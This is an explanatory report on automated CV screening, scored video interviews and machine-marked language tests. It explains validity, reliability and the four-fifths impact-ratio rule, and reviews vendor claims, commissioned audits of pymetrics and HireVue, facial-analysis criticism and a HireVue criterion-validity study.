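# Automated CV screening, video interviews and language tests: validity claims and documented failures

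## How the software produces a score and how a selection test is judged

Automated selection software scores applicants for a job, a university place or a visa, and an organisation uses the score to decide whether to consider them further. CV screening software ranks written applications. Video interview software scores recorded answers to set questions. Language test software marks speech and writing that a human examiner would once have marked.

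*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, a figure that presumably includes simple keyword filters as well as machine learning. It also reports that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from HireVue, a company best known for video interviews.

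Buyers of any such tool need to know whether its scores mean what they think they mean, and whether it turns away one group more often than another. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, puts the first question in the form that matters legally: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026, on CV-scoring software). A tool can do well on either question and badly on the other, so each needs its own kind of evidence.

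### One applicant, three scores

A payroll clerk in Manila who wants to work for a large company abroad might upload her CV to the company's careers page, where a CV ranker processes it before any recruiter reads it.

A parser first extracts the text from her file and sorts it into fields such as employers, dates, job titles and skills. If her two-column layout leads the parser to attach the wrong dates to a job, six years of experience can turn into two, and the later steps carry the error forward because they cannot detect it.

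The ranker then compares her CV with the job posting. The crudest method is to count shared keywords. Newer rankers use a language model, a program that can read, compare and write documents after training on large amounts of text. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, found variants of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, used in both parsing and matching. A typical matching model turns the CV and the posting into two long lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. It can therefore match "ran payroll for 300 staff" with "salary administration", even though the phrases share no words. An employer can also give both documents to a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a score out of 100.

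Once her CV has a score, the employer can use it to rank her against other applicants or apply a cutoff. In a ranking, she might come 212th out of 2,400, and a recruiter reads down from the top until there are enough people to interview. With a cutoff, everyone above a set score goes through. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite processing speeds of roughly one CV a second, so scoring all 2,400 takes about forty minutes.

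Bommasani and colleagues describe this last step in pymetrics, a product that scores applicants on online games instead of CVs. Its model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 become "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend", though some clients prefer three colours or five tiers. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average. No hiring team reads that many, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

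To build a model for a job, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people who already held the job and random profiles from its database, then trained the model to tell the two groups apart. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays the games like the current staff. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether high scorers also do the job well.

Employers usually buy the ranker from a vendor, and its output determines whether a person ever reads an application. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, vendors design the algorithms and employers choose the settings, but employers can't inspect the algorithms and vendors see little of how customers use them. They argue that a parser can be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cutoff, so testing the parser alone would miss the problem.

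If the clerk gets through, the company sends her a link to an asynchronous interview, in which she records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Speech recognition software turns her recording into a transcript. A program then extracts features, meaning properties it can count or measure, such as the words she chose or the length of her answers. Some products also use facial expressions and vocal characteristics, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi. A model, often trained on older recordings that human raters had marked, combines the features into a score for a quality such as communication skill. The employer pays for this too, and uses the score to decide who meets a manager.

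She also has to prove her English to get a visa, so she books a test such as Pearson's PTE Academic, which relies heavily on machine scoring. She completes tasks such as reading a passage aloud or summarising a lecture, and software scores her responses for qualities like pronunciation and grammar (the validation studies of these tests describe how). The task scores add up to a result, which the immigration authority compares with its pass mark.

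Employers buy CV rankers, but the clerk pays for her own language test. The authority or university that relies on the test sets the pass mark and leaves the scoring to the test company. Some employers also buy spoken-language tests directly, for call-centre jobs for instance. A pass mark is a policy choice, so the same result can be enough for one university and too low for another. For someone who falls one point short, though, it is as decisive as a cutoff in a CV ranker.

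### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is when the same person is measured again or by another rater. A researcher could check the reliability of a video interview by having a few hundred applicants record it twice, a week apart, and seeing whether those who scored high the first time did so again. For a language test, candidates could sit two versions a fortnight apart.

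Software has a cheap kind of consistency that is easy to confuse with this. Many scoring models return the same number every time they process the same file. Bommasani and colleagues made good use of that property: they ran stored game results through pymetrics models for jobs that the applicants had never applied for. But the same file twice is not the same person twice. The clerk might get quite a different score on a day when she slept badly or had a worse microphone. (A chatbot asked for a mark out of 100 may not even give the same file the same mark.)

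Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score in a given way and using it for a given decision. A test's validity therefore depends on how its score is used. An English test might be a good basis for admitting someone to a history degree but a poor one for choosing between two payroll clerks who both speak English all day.

One kind of evidence is convergent validity, which is how closely a score agrees with other measures of the same quality. In hiring, a researcher can compare the software's communication scores with the ratings that trained interviewers give to the same recordings. In language testing, a researcher might compare machine scores for speaking with examiners' scores for the same responses. This evidence is fairly quick to collect, but a model trained on human ratings will tend to agree with human raters even where they are wrong.

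Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters. Researchers could measure it for the video interview by comparing scores at application with supervisors' ratings a year later, and for the language test by comparing scores with first-year university grades. They usually report the result as a correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is no linear relationship between the score and the outcome.

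If scores and job performance both follow bell curves and the correlation between them, $r$, is 0.3, about 60% of the applicants who score in the top half will also be in the top half for performance. Picking at random would give 50%. At $r = 0.5$ the figure is about 67%. Either correlation would be useful to an employer filling 500 posts, but both leave a lot of room for error in judging a single applicant.

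Criterion studies have no outcomes for rejected applicants, because the company never sees them work and the university never grades them. The people who got in all have fairly high scores, which usually makes the correlation look weaker than it would be among all applicants. An employer can avoid the year's wait by testing its current staff instead, but people who already have the job may not try as hard as people who want it.

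Reliability also sets a ceiling on criterion validity. Under the standard model of measurement error, in which errors are random and unrelated to each other,

$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the score and the outcome, $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the score and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the outcome measure. If the interview score has a reliability of 0.81 and the supervisors' ratings only 0.49, the observed correlation can't be expected to pass 0.63, however good the interview is. Noisy supervisors can make a decent test look mediocre.

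A highly reliable test can have no validity. Imagine a ranker that recommends every applicant born on an even-numbered day of the month. It would give each applicant the same result every time, and it would recommend about half of the men and about half of the women, so comparing the two groups would reveal no problem. But it wouldn't predict how well anyone would do the job. A real tool could fail in a similar way by rewarding long CVs or good webcams, and its scores could be just as consistent.

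A lifting test for a warehouse job may predict performance well and still pass a smaller share of women than of men. Comparing the selection rates of different groups therefore doesn't show whether a test is valid.

### Selection rates, the impact ratio and chance

The usual way to compare groups starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends or advances:

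$$s_g = \frac{\text{applicants in group } g \text{ whom the tool recommends}}{\text{all applicants in group } g}$$

The impact ratio divides a group's rate by the rate of the group with the highest one:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\text{highest}}}$$

Under the US four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. It may indicate adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. New York City's law on hiring tools requires audits that report the same ratio.

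Suppose a CV ranker recommends 200 of 400 men and 114 of 300 women. The rates are 50% and 38%, and the impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76, which is below the line. It could still be luck, though. To see how likely that is, Bommasani and colleagues use a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between the rates by the amount of random variation to expect in groups of that size:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

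Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example, $\hat{p}$ is 314 ÷ 700, or about 0.449, and the denominator is about 0.038. Taking women as group 1, $z$ is −0.12 ÷ 0.038, or about −3.2. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when $z$, ignoring its sign, is at least 1.96. If the ranker favoured neither group, chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, and a gap as large as the one in the example about once in 600 tries.

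Now shrink the numbers, and then change them slightly:

| Men recommended | Women recommended | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 | 114 of 300 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | −3.2 |
| 20 of 40 | 11 of 30 | 50% and 37% | 0.73 | −1.1 |
| 200 of 400 | 120 of 300 | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | −2.6 |

With 70 applicants the impact ratio is 0.73, worse than with 700, but $z$ is only −1.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, and one more recommended woman would have raised the ratio to 0.80. These figures don't show that the ranker is biased, but they don't rule it out either, because a biased ranker could easily produce them.

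In the bottom row, by contrast, the ratio is exactly 0.80, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

Four US federal agencies, including the EEOC, adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the Guidelines, a difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a 1979 commentary, the agencies call the rule a "rule of thumb" and say it is not a legal definition of discrimination. They preferred it to a significance test for everyday use because such a test will often miss even a large real difference when there are few hires.

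One of the agencies' examples shows that comparing selection rates can give a different impression from comparing rejection rates. In the example, rejecting everyone with an arrest record would rule out 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact because the figures came from a large national sample.

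### The job-relatedness defence

A low impact ratio does not by itself make a tool unlawful in the United States. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court did not require proof that the company meant to discriminate, but it allowed employers to defend a requirement by showing that it relates to job performance.

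Congress wrote a version of this into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the three steps a claim now has. First, the applicant has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

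Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can otherwise justify it. An employer can validate a test with a criterion study, by showing that its content represents important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist, or by showing that it measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job. According to the EEOC text, evidence good enough to justify a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people with the same test, which bears directly on software that ranks CVs.

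But where a procedure has no adverse impact, the Guidelines require no validity study. The even-birthday ranker would probably never have to face one.

All of this is now in dispute. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines unconstitutional, arguing mainly that liability for unequal results pushes employers to decide by race to avoid lawsuits. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department risked a lawsuit if it used the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, and threw them out. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was also unlawful discrimination. The Office reads the law as presuming that tests are job-related and requiring an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, which is a much lower bar than a validation study. Burrows, by contrast, sees the same law as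 one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account when software rejects qualified people for reasons nobody can explain.

The opinion doesn't have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and applicants can still sue over adverse impact. But federal agencies have begun to act on it. In July 2026 the OPM, the US government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. By October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would remove the federal source of the four-fifths rule, but the three steps, including the job-relatedness defence, would stay in the statute unless Congress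 changed it.

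## What vendors claim and what their own audits examined

An employer that has to defend a hiring tool as job-related usually needs the vendor's evidence. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, employers often receive a high-level summary instead of detailed documentation, even though they are legally liable.

### What vendors promised and what they disclosed

Vendors promise better hires, less bias, more objectivity and less time spent on interviews. The claim about time is the easiest to believe, because software can get through recordings faster than people can. *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019), a Washington Post investigation of HireVue, reported that Hilton credited the company's automated interviews with cutting its average hiring time from six weeks to five days. Unilever credited HireVue with helping to save 100,000 hours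 of interviewing and about $1 million a year. These figures come from the customers themselves, and they don't show that the people hired were any better.

Unilever's head of human resources also said HireVue had helped raise "diversity hires" by about 16%. Harwell's article gives no comparison group, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise came from the software rather than from other changes Unilever made.

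HireVue based its claim of objectivity on the flaws of human recruiters. Loren Larsen, then its chief technology officer, told Harwell that recruiters reject people all the time over their shoes or how they tucked in their shirts, and that algorithms remove most of this. He may well be right about recruiters, but a tool that ignores shoes could still score candidates on something equally irrelevant.

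The most systematic look at vendors' evidence is now several years old. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, started from 322 recruitment companies and narrowed them down to 18 that sold algorithmic assessments for screening applicants. In April 2019 they searched each vendor's website, read its white papers and watched its webinars. Four of the vendors show how the claims compared with the evidence:

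| Vendor | Claim on its website | Information on validation | Information on adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" | None | Cites the four-fifths rule |
| Koru | "does not show bias against women or minority respondents" | Some description | Discusses it |
| PredictiveHire | "AI bias is testable, hence fixable" | None | Cites the four-fifths rule |
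| Knockri | "unbiased because of its full spectrum database" | None | Mentions bias only |

Of the 18 vendors, 13 published nothing about validation, and two more claimed to have validated their products but gave no details. Good&Co published the most rigorous studies, but they covered its personality questions, not the algorithm that recommended people for "culture fit". Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, at least in general terms, and seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance.

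Raghavan and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the law. The Uniform Guidelines require validation only where there is adverse impact, so if a vendor keeps its impact ratios above 0.8, its customers don't have to validate the tool, and validation becomes a business decision. The researchers looked only at public material and avoided asking for product demonstrations, so some vendors may have shown validation studies only to customers.

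Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) count over 250 commercial AI tools for human resources and conclude that independent evidence for vendors' claims about reducing bias is still rare. Their review covers literature and regulation, so it can't show whether the share of vendors that publish validation studies has risen since 2019.

Their review adds that disclosure by one vendor may no longer be enough. An employer might buy a parser from one company and a ranking model from another, and receive its applicants through LinkedIn or Indeed, which hold data an auditor would need but have no obligation to share it. Each supplier also updates its part on its own schedule, so an audit can be out of date within months. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if everyone cooperated fully, no single company could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, because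 an employer that keeps every applicant's result could at least compare selection rates at the end of the process, though it would struggle to work out which part caused a gap.

### Structured interviews and the software that scores them

By October 2021 HireVue was publishing more. *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by four of the company's staff, opens with decades of research on structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions and trained people rate the answers in a standard way. That research does show that structured interviews predict job performance. The white paper then suggests that machine learning may improve on these interviews.

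The older studies tested human interviewers, however. They support HireVue's choice of standard questions, but they can't show that its software scores the answers well. Agreement between the software and human raters doesn't settle this either. If $a$ is the correlation between the software's scores and human ratings, and $b$ is the correlation between human ratings and job performance, then the correlation $r$ between the software's scores and job performance can fall anywhere in this range:

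$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.65, about the middle of the range HireVue reports for its interviews, and $b$ is 0.4. Then $r$ could be anything from −0.44 to 0.96. If the software's scores reflect only what the human raters pick up, plus random noise, $r$ would be 0.26. The extremes are unlikely, but a company has to measure $r$ to know its value.

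Leutner and colleagues report some direct measurements, but the highest correlation in their table, 0.49 for flight attendants, is with "hiring outcomes", not job performance.

They also explain how HireVue reduces gaps between groups. A program looks for features that add little to a model's accuracy but a lot to the difference between groups, then removes them or gives them less weight, and HireVue retrains the model. In one model with 13,335 features, "cognitive state words" (presumably words like "think" and "know") accounted for 0.19% of the model's performance but 7% of the gender difference, so HireVue deleted them. In an example of the whole process, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.76 to 0.93, while the model's correlation fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. (The passing rates printed beside the first ratio, 53% and 80%, would give 0.66.) The correlation is with the measure the model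 was trained to reproduce, so an employer can't tell from the example whether the change made the tool better or worse at predicting job performance.

### Facial analysis

HireVue's earlier models scored faces as well as words. Nathan Mondragon, the company's chief psychologist, told Harwell that a standard 30-minute assessment could yield up to 500,000 data points and that facial movements could make up 29% of a score. The software used those movements to estimate, for instance, how excited an applicant seemed about a task or how they would behave around angry customers.

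Estimates like these depend on detecting a movement and then inferring something about the person from it. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist, objected to the inference. She and four colleagues had reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on faces and emotion. They found that typical studies fail to capture how differently people express emotions in real life, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Barrett told Harwell that software can tell a smile from a frown, but that people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. A model that treats a scowl as anger could give a salesperson a lower score for concentrating on a question.

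Even if people who scowl in interviews turn out to sell less, a vendor has reason to care what a scowl means. Raghavan and colleagues warn that a correlation nobody can explain may not hold for new applicants or last over time. Faces also carry information about ethnicity, age and health, which a model may pick up without anyone noticing. Many vendors bought their facial analysis from specialist firms such as Affectiva, so they couldn't check it thoroughly.

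On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. EPIC's *In re HireVue* sets out the main allegations. EPIC called it deceptive for HireVue to deny using facial recognition while it analysed facial expressions. This allegation depends partly on how "facial recognition" is defined. Many people use the term to mean identifying a person, but EPIC relied on a broader FTC definition that includes predicting emotions from a face. EPIC also called it unfair to score people with secret, unproven algorithms without letting them see their scores or meaningfully challenge them. EPIC's page on the case lists no FTC ruling.

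HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped visual analysis from its assessments. Zuloaga (2021) explained in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's website, that for most jobs visual analysis correlated much less with performance than the other parts of the assessment did, and that it added nothing significant once the software had analysed the applicant's language. In Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said that nonverbal data contributed just 4% to predictive accuracy even for a role with a lot of customer contact, which was too little to justify the public concern about bias.

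The 29% and the 4% measure different things and may come from different models. Still, if both are roughly right, faces could have strongly influenced some applicants' scores while adding very little to the scores' accuracy. HireVue didn't concede Barrett's point that expressions don't reliably show what people feel.

It's also hard to say how much the complaint mattered. HireVue says its own research led it to remove visual analysis from new models in early 2020, a few months after EPIC filed. A commentary Low (2021) reposted on his blog says the AI fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board had quit in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis. Existing models kept the feature until their annual review, so some applicants were probably still scored on their faces when the company made its announcement.

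### The audits of pymetrics and HireVue

In 2020 pymetrics paid a team at Northeastern University to check its claim that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that pymetrics paid the full amount, as a grant to the university, before it saw the findings. The auditors could publish whatever they found after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but it states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

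The auditors received the source code and working files for seven completed models. Only one came with its data, so they spent most of their time on it. pymetrics picked five of the other six at random from recent work and included the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests.

The auditors found that pymetrics' code calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and that it didn't use sex or race to train the models. Posing as a malicious client, they submitted manipulated data about current staff to try to get a biased model past the checks, and failed every time. But the software didn't stop a pymetrics employee from skipping the checks and releasing a model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

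Some groups skipped more games or parts of games than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players, which could have distorted the bias tests. Wilson and colleagues could check this only because they had the data. They tried other ways of filling the gaps and found no substantive change in the impact ratios, so they concluded that pymetrics had passed.

The test pymetrics passed used one definition of fairness. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or to look at combined groups such as Black women. They didn't check how models performed after release, and the test data came from past players who had volunteered their sex and race, who may differ from the people applying for a particular job. (Bommasani and colleagues later studied pymetrics' results among real applicants.) The auditors also didn't examine whether the games predict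 job performance, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists, so the even-birthday ranker could have satisfied all five of their questions. The company showed them a confidential presentation of validation results, which they urged it to publish.

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. In that use, the highest scorers go on to an interview, the lowest are rejected and a person reviews the rest. The audit leaves out the assessments HireVue builds for individual customers.

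ORCAA relied mainly on conversations with HireVue staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the assessment could fail them. It then reviewed HireVue's documents and agreed a list of fixes. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also said the scores accurately predict those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would give, but the published report contains no correlations or impact ratios to support this.

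The audit found a problem that an outsider would probably have missed. HireVue sent about 5% of videos to human reviewers because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue responded by having the software score short answers, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA doesn't report how those candidates then scored, which matters more to them than whether a person or software scores them. It also didn't check whether HireVue had made the fixes, and a study of how accents affect scores was still in progress.

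Zuloaga described the audited product as "a representative pre-built assessment". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, so it had warned that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

HireVue also commissioned Richard Landers, an organisational psychologist, to review the science behind its assessments. HireVue says he interviewed its science team and read close to 1,000 pages of documentation. The auditor of a product from Harver, another vendor, inspected documents, interviewed staff and observed selected tests. The *Harver SSP Public Summary* notes that no generally accepted standards exist for this kind of work, so a vendor's "independent audit" can involve attacking the source code or consist mostly of reading and interviews.

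The best argument for commissioned audits is that they give auditors access to the code, without which nobody outside pymetrics could have tried to get a biased model past its checks. Wilson and colleagues also defended paying auditors because they worried that few people could afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted as objective. ORCAA adds that a documented model is easier to audit than a recruiter's private judgement, and that most companies don't commission an independent audit.

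Vendors agree the scope of their audits and can leave out questions they would rather not answer. Neither the pymetrics nor the ORCAA audit tested whether high scorers did better at the job. Vendors can also limit what the public sees. pymetrics had the auditors remove a section on how it trains its models from their full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, though the co-authored paper gives a less detailed version. I think the pymetrics audit is good evidence that the company's bias checks worked as described in 2020, and that ORCAA's audit is much weaker evidence because ORCAA accepted more of the vendor's account without checking it.

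### The Joonko case

A hiring start-up's allegedly false claims have also led to criminal charges in the United States, although the alleged victims were investors. Joonko claimed to use AI to help employers find candidates from underrepresented groups. In June 2024 the US securities regulator, the SEC, charged its founder, Ilit Raz, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million by lying about Joonko's customers, its revenue and the number of candidates on its platform (SEC, 2024). Federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment for securities fraud and wire fraud the same day (Rhinesmith, Marcus and Schaedler, *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*). The authorities allege that Raz produced false bank statements and forged contracts when one investor became suspicious (PYMNTS, *SEC, US Attorney Charge Joonko Founder Ilit Raz With Fraud*). The SEC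 did not accuse Raz in its announcement of misstating how well the software chose candidates.

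## Validation studies of scored video interviews

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether high scorers do the job well, which the commissioned audits had not done. The researchers built scoring models for fifteen competencies, such as dependability and problem solving, and compared the scores with job performance at five workplaces. They knew of no earlier study that had done this for automated video interviews. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue and the fifth for Utah State University.

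### How a model learns to imitate raters

The researchers began with recorded answers from real applicants in the United States, mostly for entry-level jobs. Each question targeted one competency. A question on composure, for instance, asked applicants to describe a stressful situation at work and how they coped.

HireVue hired 30 people with little experience of rating interviews and trained them for up to two hours, then for another hour or more on each competency. They marked answers from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), using a guide that described typical behaviour at different levels. For adaptability, the guide described a novice as complaining about the extra effort a change will take and an expert as seeing a chance to learn. At least two people marked each answer without conferring, and the model had to predict the average of their marks.

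Speech recognition software then produced a transcript, and other software turned it into numbers. Thousands of these indicated whether a particular word appeared. Another 768 came from RoBERTa, a language model that takes context into account, so "green" in "a green car" gets different numbers from "green" in "a green initiative". The models used only the applicant's words, not their voice or face.

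The adaptability model had 9,175 inputs but only 2,829 rated answers to learn from. With so few examples, a model can easily mistake coincidences for patterns, so the researchers used ridge regression, a method that keeps the weight on each input small. They also added a penalty for differences between demographic groups. In outline, the program looks for the weights that minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{size of the weights} + \beta \times \text{gap between groups}$$

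A larger $\lambda$ protects more against coincidences. A larger $\beta$ narrows the gap between groups but usually makes the model agree less with the raters. Two psychologists looked at this trade-off and chose $\beta$ for each model.

Job performance plays no part in this training. The model learns to predict what raters would say, which includes their mistakes. Suppose that a rater's mark is

$$y = q + b + e$$

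where $q$ is the real quality of the answer, $b$ is a bias that all the raters share and $e$ is one rater's random error. Averaging several raters and training on many answers removes much of $e$. But $b$ stays, because the best prediction of the raters' marks includes their shared bias. If they all give half a point extra to people who sound polished, the model will learn to look for the words that polished people use. Comparing its scores with more marks from the same raters won't reveal the problem, since the bias is in both.

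HireVue says in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) that its scores are highly similar to those of expert interviewers "but without the unconscious biases". The penalty can narrow average gaps by sex, age and race, but it doesn't remove a preference the raters share, such as one for confident speakers over shy ones. Who the raters are also matters. In the study by Liff and colleagues, 47% were White, 40% Asian and 13% Hispanic. None were Black, although more than half the applicants at two of the five workplaces were. That doesn't prove the raters were unfair, and on most competencies they gave Black and White applicants very similar marks.

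### Agreement with raters and overlap between competencies

The researchers divided the rated answers into ten parts, trained the models on nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, a measure of convergent validity. This is closer to the maximum than it looks, because the averaged human ratings had a reliability of only 0.66. Under the standard model of measurement error, even a perfect model would correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{0.66}$, or 0.81.

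HireVue now reports an average of 0.69 across 19 competencies, from 99,411 ratings by about 60 raters. It also says it re-scored or removed answers on which raters differed widely. This is reasonable for training data, but if the company did the same to its test data, 0.69 overstates how well the software scores answers that people find hard to judge.

The scores are supposed to measure different things, but they overlap a lot. Using 48,252 interviews from 34 organisations, Liff and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.58 between the software's scores for different competencies. Six of the fifteen show the pattern:

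| Competency | Correlation with human ratings | Average correlation with other competencies | Correlation with a second interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Composure | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Dependability | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Communication | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Adaptability | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Team orientation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

For 13 of the 15 competencies, the models' scores correlated significantly more strongly with human ratings than with other competencies. The researchers take this as initial evidence that the models can distinguish between competencies, but they call the evidence as a whole mixed.

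Even that may be generous, because 0.66 measures agreement between software and people, while 0.58 measures agreement between two scores from similar software. A better test would be whether the composure score agrees more with human ratings of composure than with human ratings of compassion for the same answer. This test wasn't possible because raters marked each answer only for communication and one other competency.

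Some overlap is probably real, since dependable people may also tend to be calm. Human interviewers have trouble separating these qualities too. But the composure score correlated 0.83 with the communication score from the same interview and only 0.70 with the composure score from a second interview, partly because the communication score uses all the answers, including the one about composure. Still, an employer who buys the test to measure calmness under pressure may instead be measuring how well people talk about it.

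The overlap also limits how much employers can change the results by reweighting the scores. HireVue lets customers give extra weight to a competency such as teamwork. If five scores all correlate at 0.58 with one another, doubling the weight of one produces a total that correlates at 0.99 with the original, so the ranking of applicants would barely change.

For reliability, the researchers used people who had applied more than once, on average about six weeks apart. The average correlation between their first and second scores was 0.72, ranging from 0.51 for safety and compliance to 0.82 for communication. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.72 means that about 76% of the people in the top half the first time would be there again the second time. So roughly one in four applicants who passed a cutoff at the midpoint would fail on another try. (A total over several competencies should be somewhat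 steadier.)

### What a correlation of 0.24 buys

The five workplaces provided the evidence on criterion validity:

| Job | People | Measure of performance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales by phone | 228 | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 0.27 |
| Retail call centre | 165 | Quality score | 0.23 |
| Insurance customer service | 259 | Customer satisfaction | 0.26 |
| Factory maintenance | 292 | Supervisor's rating | 0.20 |
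| Insurance customer service | 180 | Supervisor's rating | 0.23 |

The average correlation, weighted by the number of people, is 0.24. All five correlations are positive and statistically significant, but well below the 0.49 correlation with hiring outcomes in HireVue's earlier white paper. Four of the five jobs were in call centres, where speaking well is a large part of the work, so the results may not hold for jobs that involve less speaking, such as payroll clerk.

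If scores and performance both follow bell curves and an employer selects the top half of applicants, the share of those selected who turn out to be above-median performers is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. For $r = 0.24$ this gives about 58%, against 50% for picking at random. Out of 1,000 applicants, the employer would select 500, of whom about 289 would be above the median instead of 250. It would also reject about 211 people who would have been above the median.

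The same test is more useful to a more selective employer. If an employer hires only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, about two-thirds of those hired will be above-median performers. Even so, the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance ($0.24^2$).

The 0.24 correlation is uncorrected. Researchers often adjust such figures upward for measurement error in the performance ratings and for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people who got the job. If the performance measures had a reliability of 0.49, correcting for measurement error alone would raise the correlation to $0.24/\sqrt{0.49}$, or 0.34. Liff and colleagues made no corrections because they had little information about how the employers had combined the scores with other selection steps.

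For comparison, they cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Sackett and colleagues, which found an average correlation of 0.32 between human ratings of structured interviews and job performance, based on 105 results. Like the 0.24, this figure is not corrected for either problem, so the two can be compared fairly, whereas a corrected figure for human interviews would exaggerate the difference. In the example above, an interview with a correlation of 0.32 would produce about 60% above-median performers, two percentage points more than the software.

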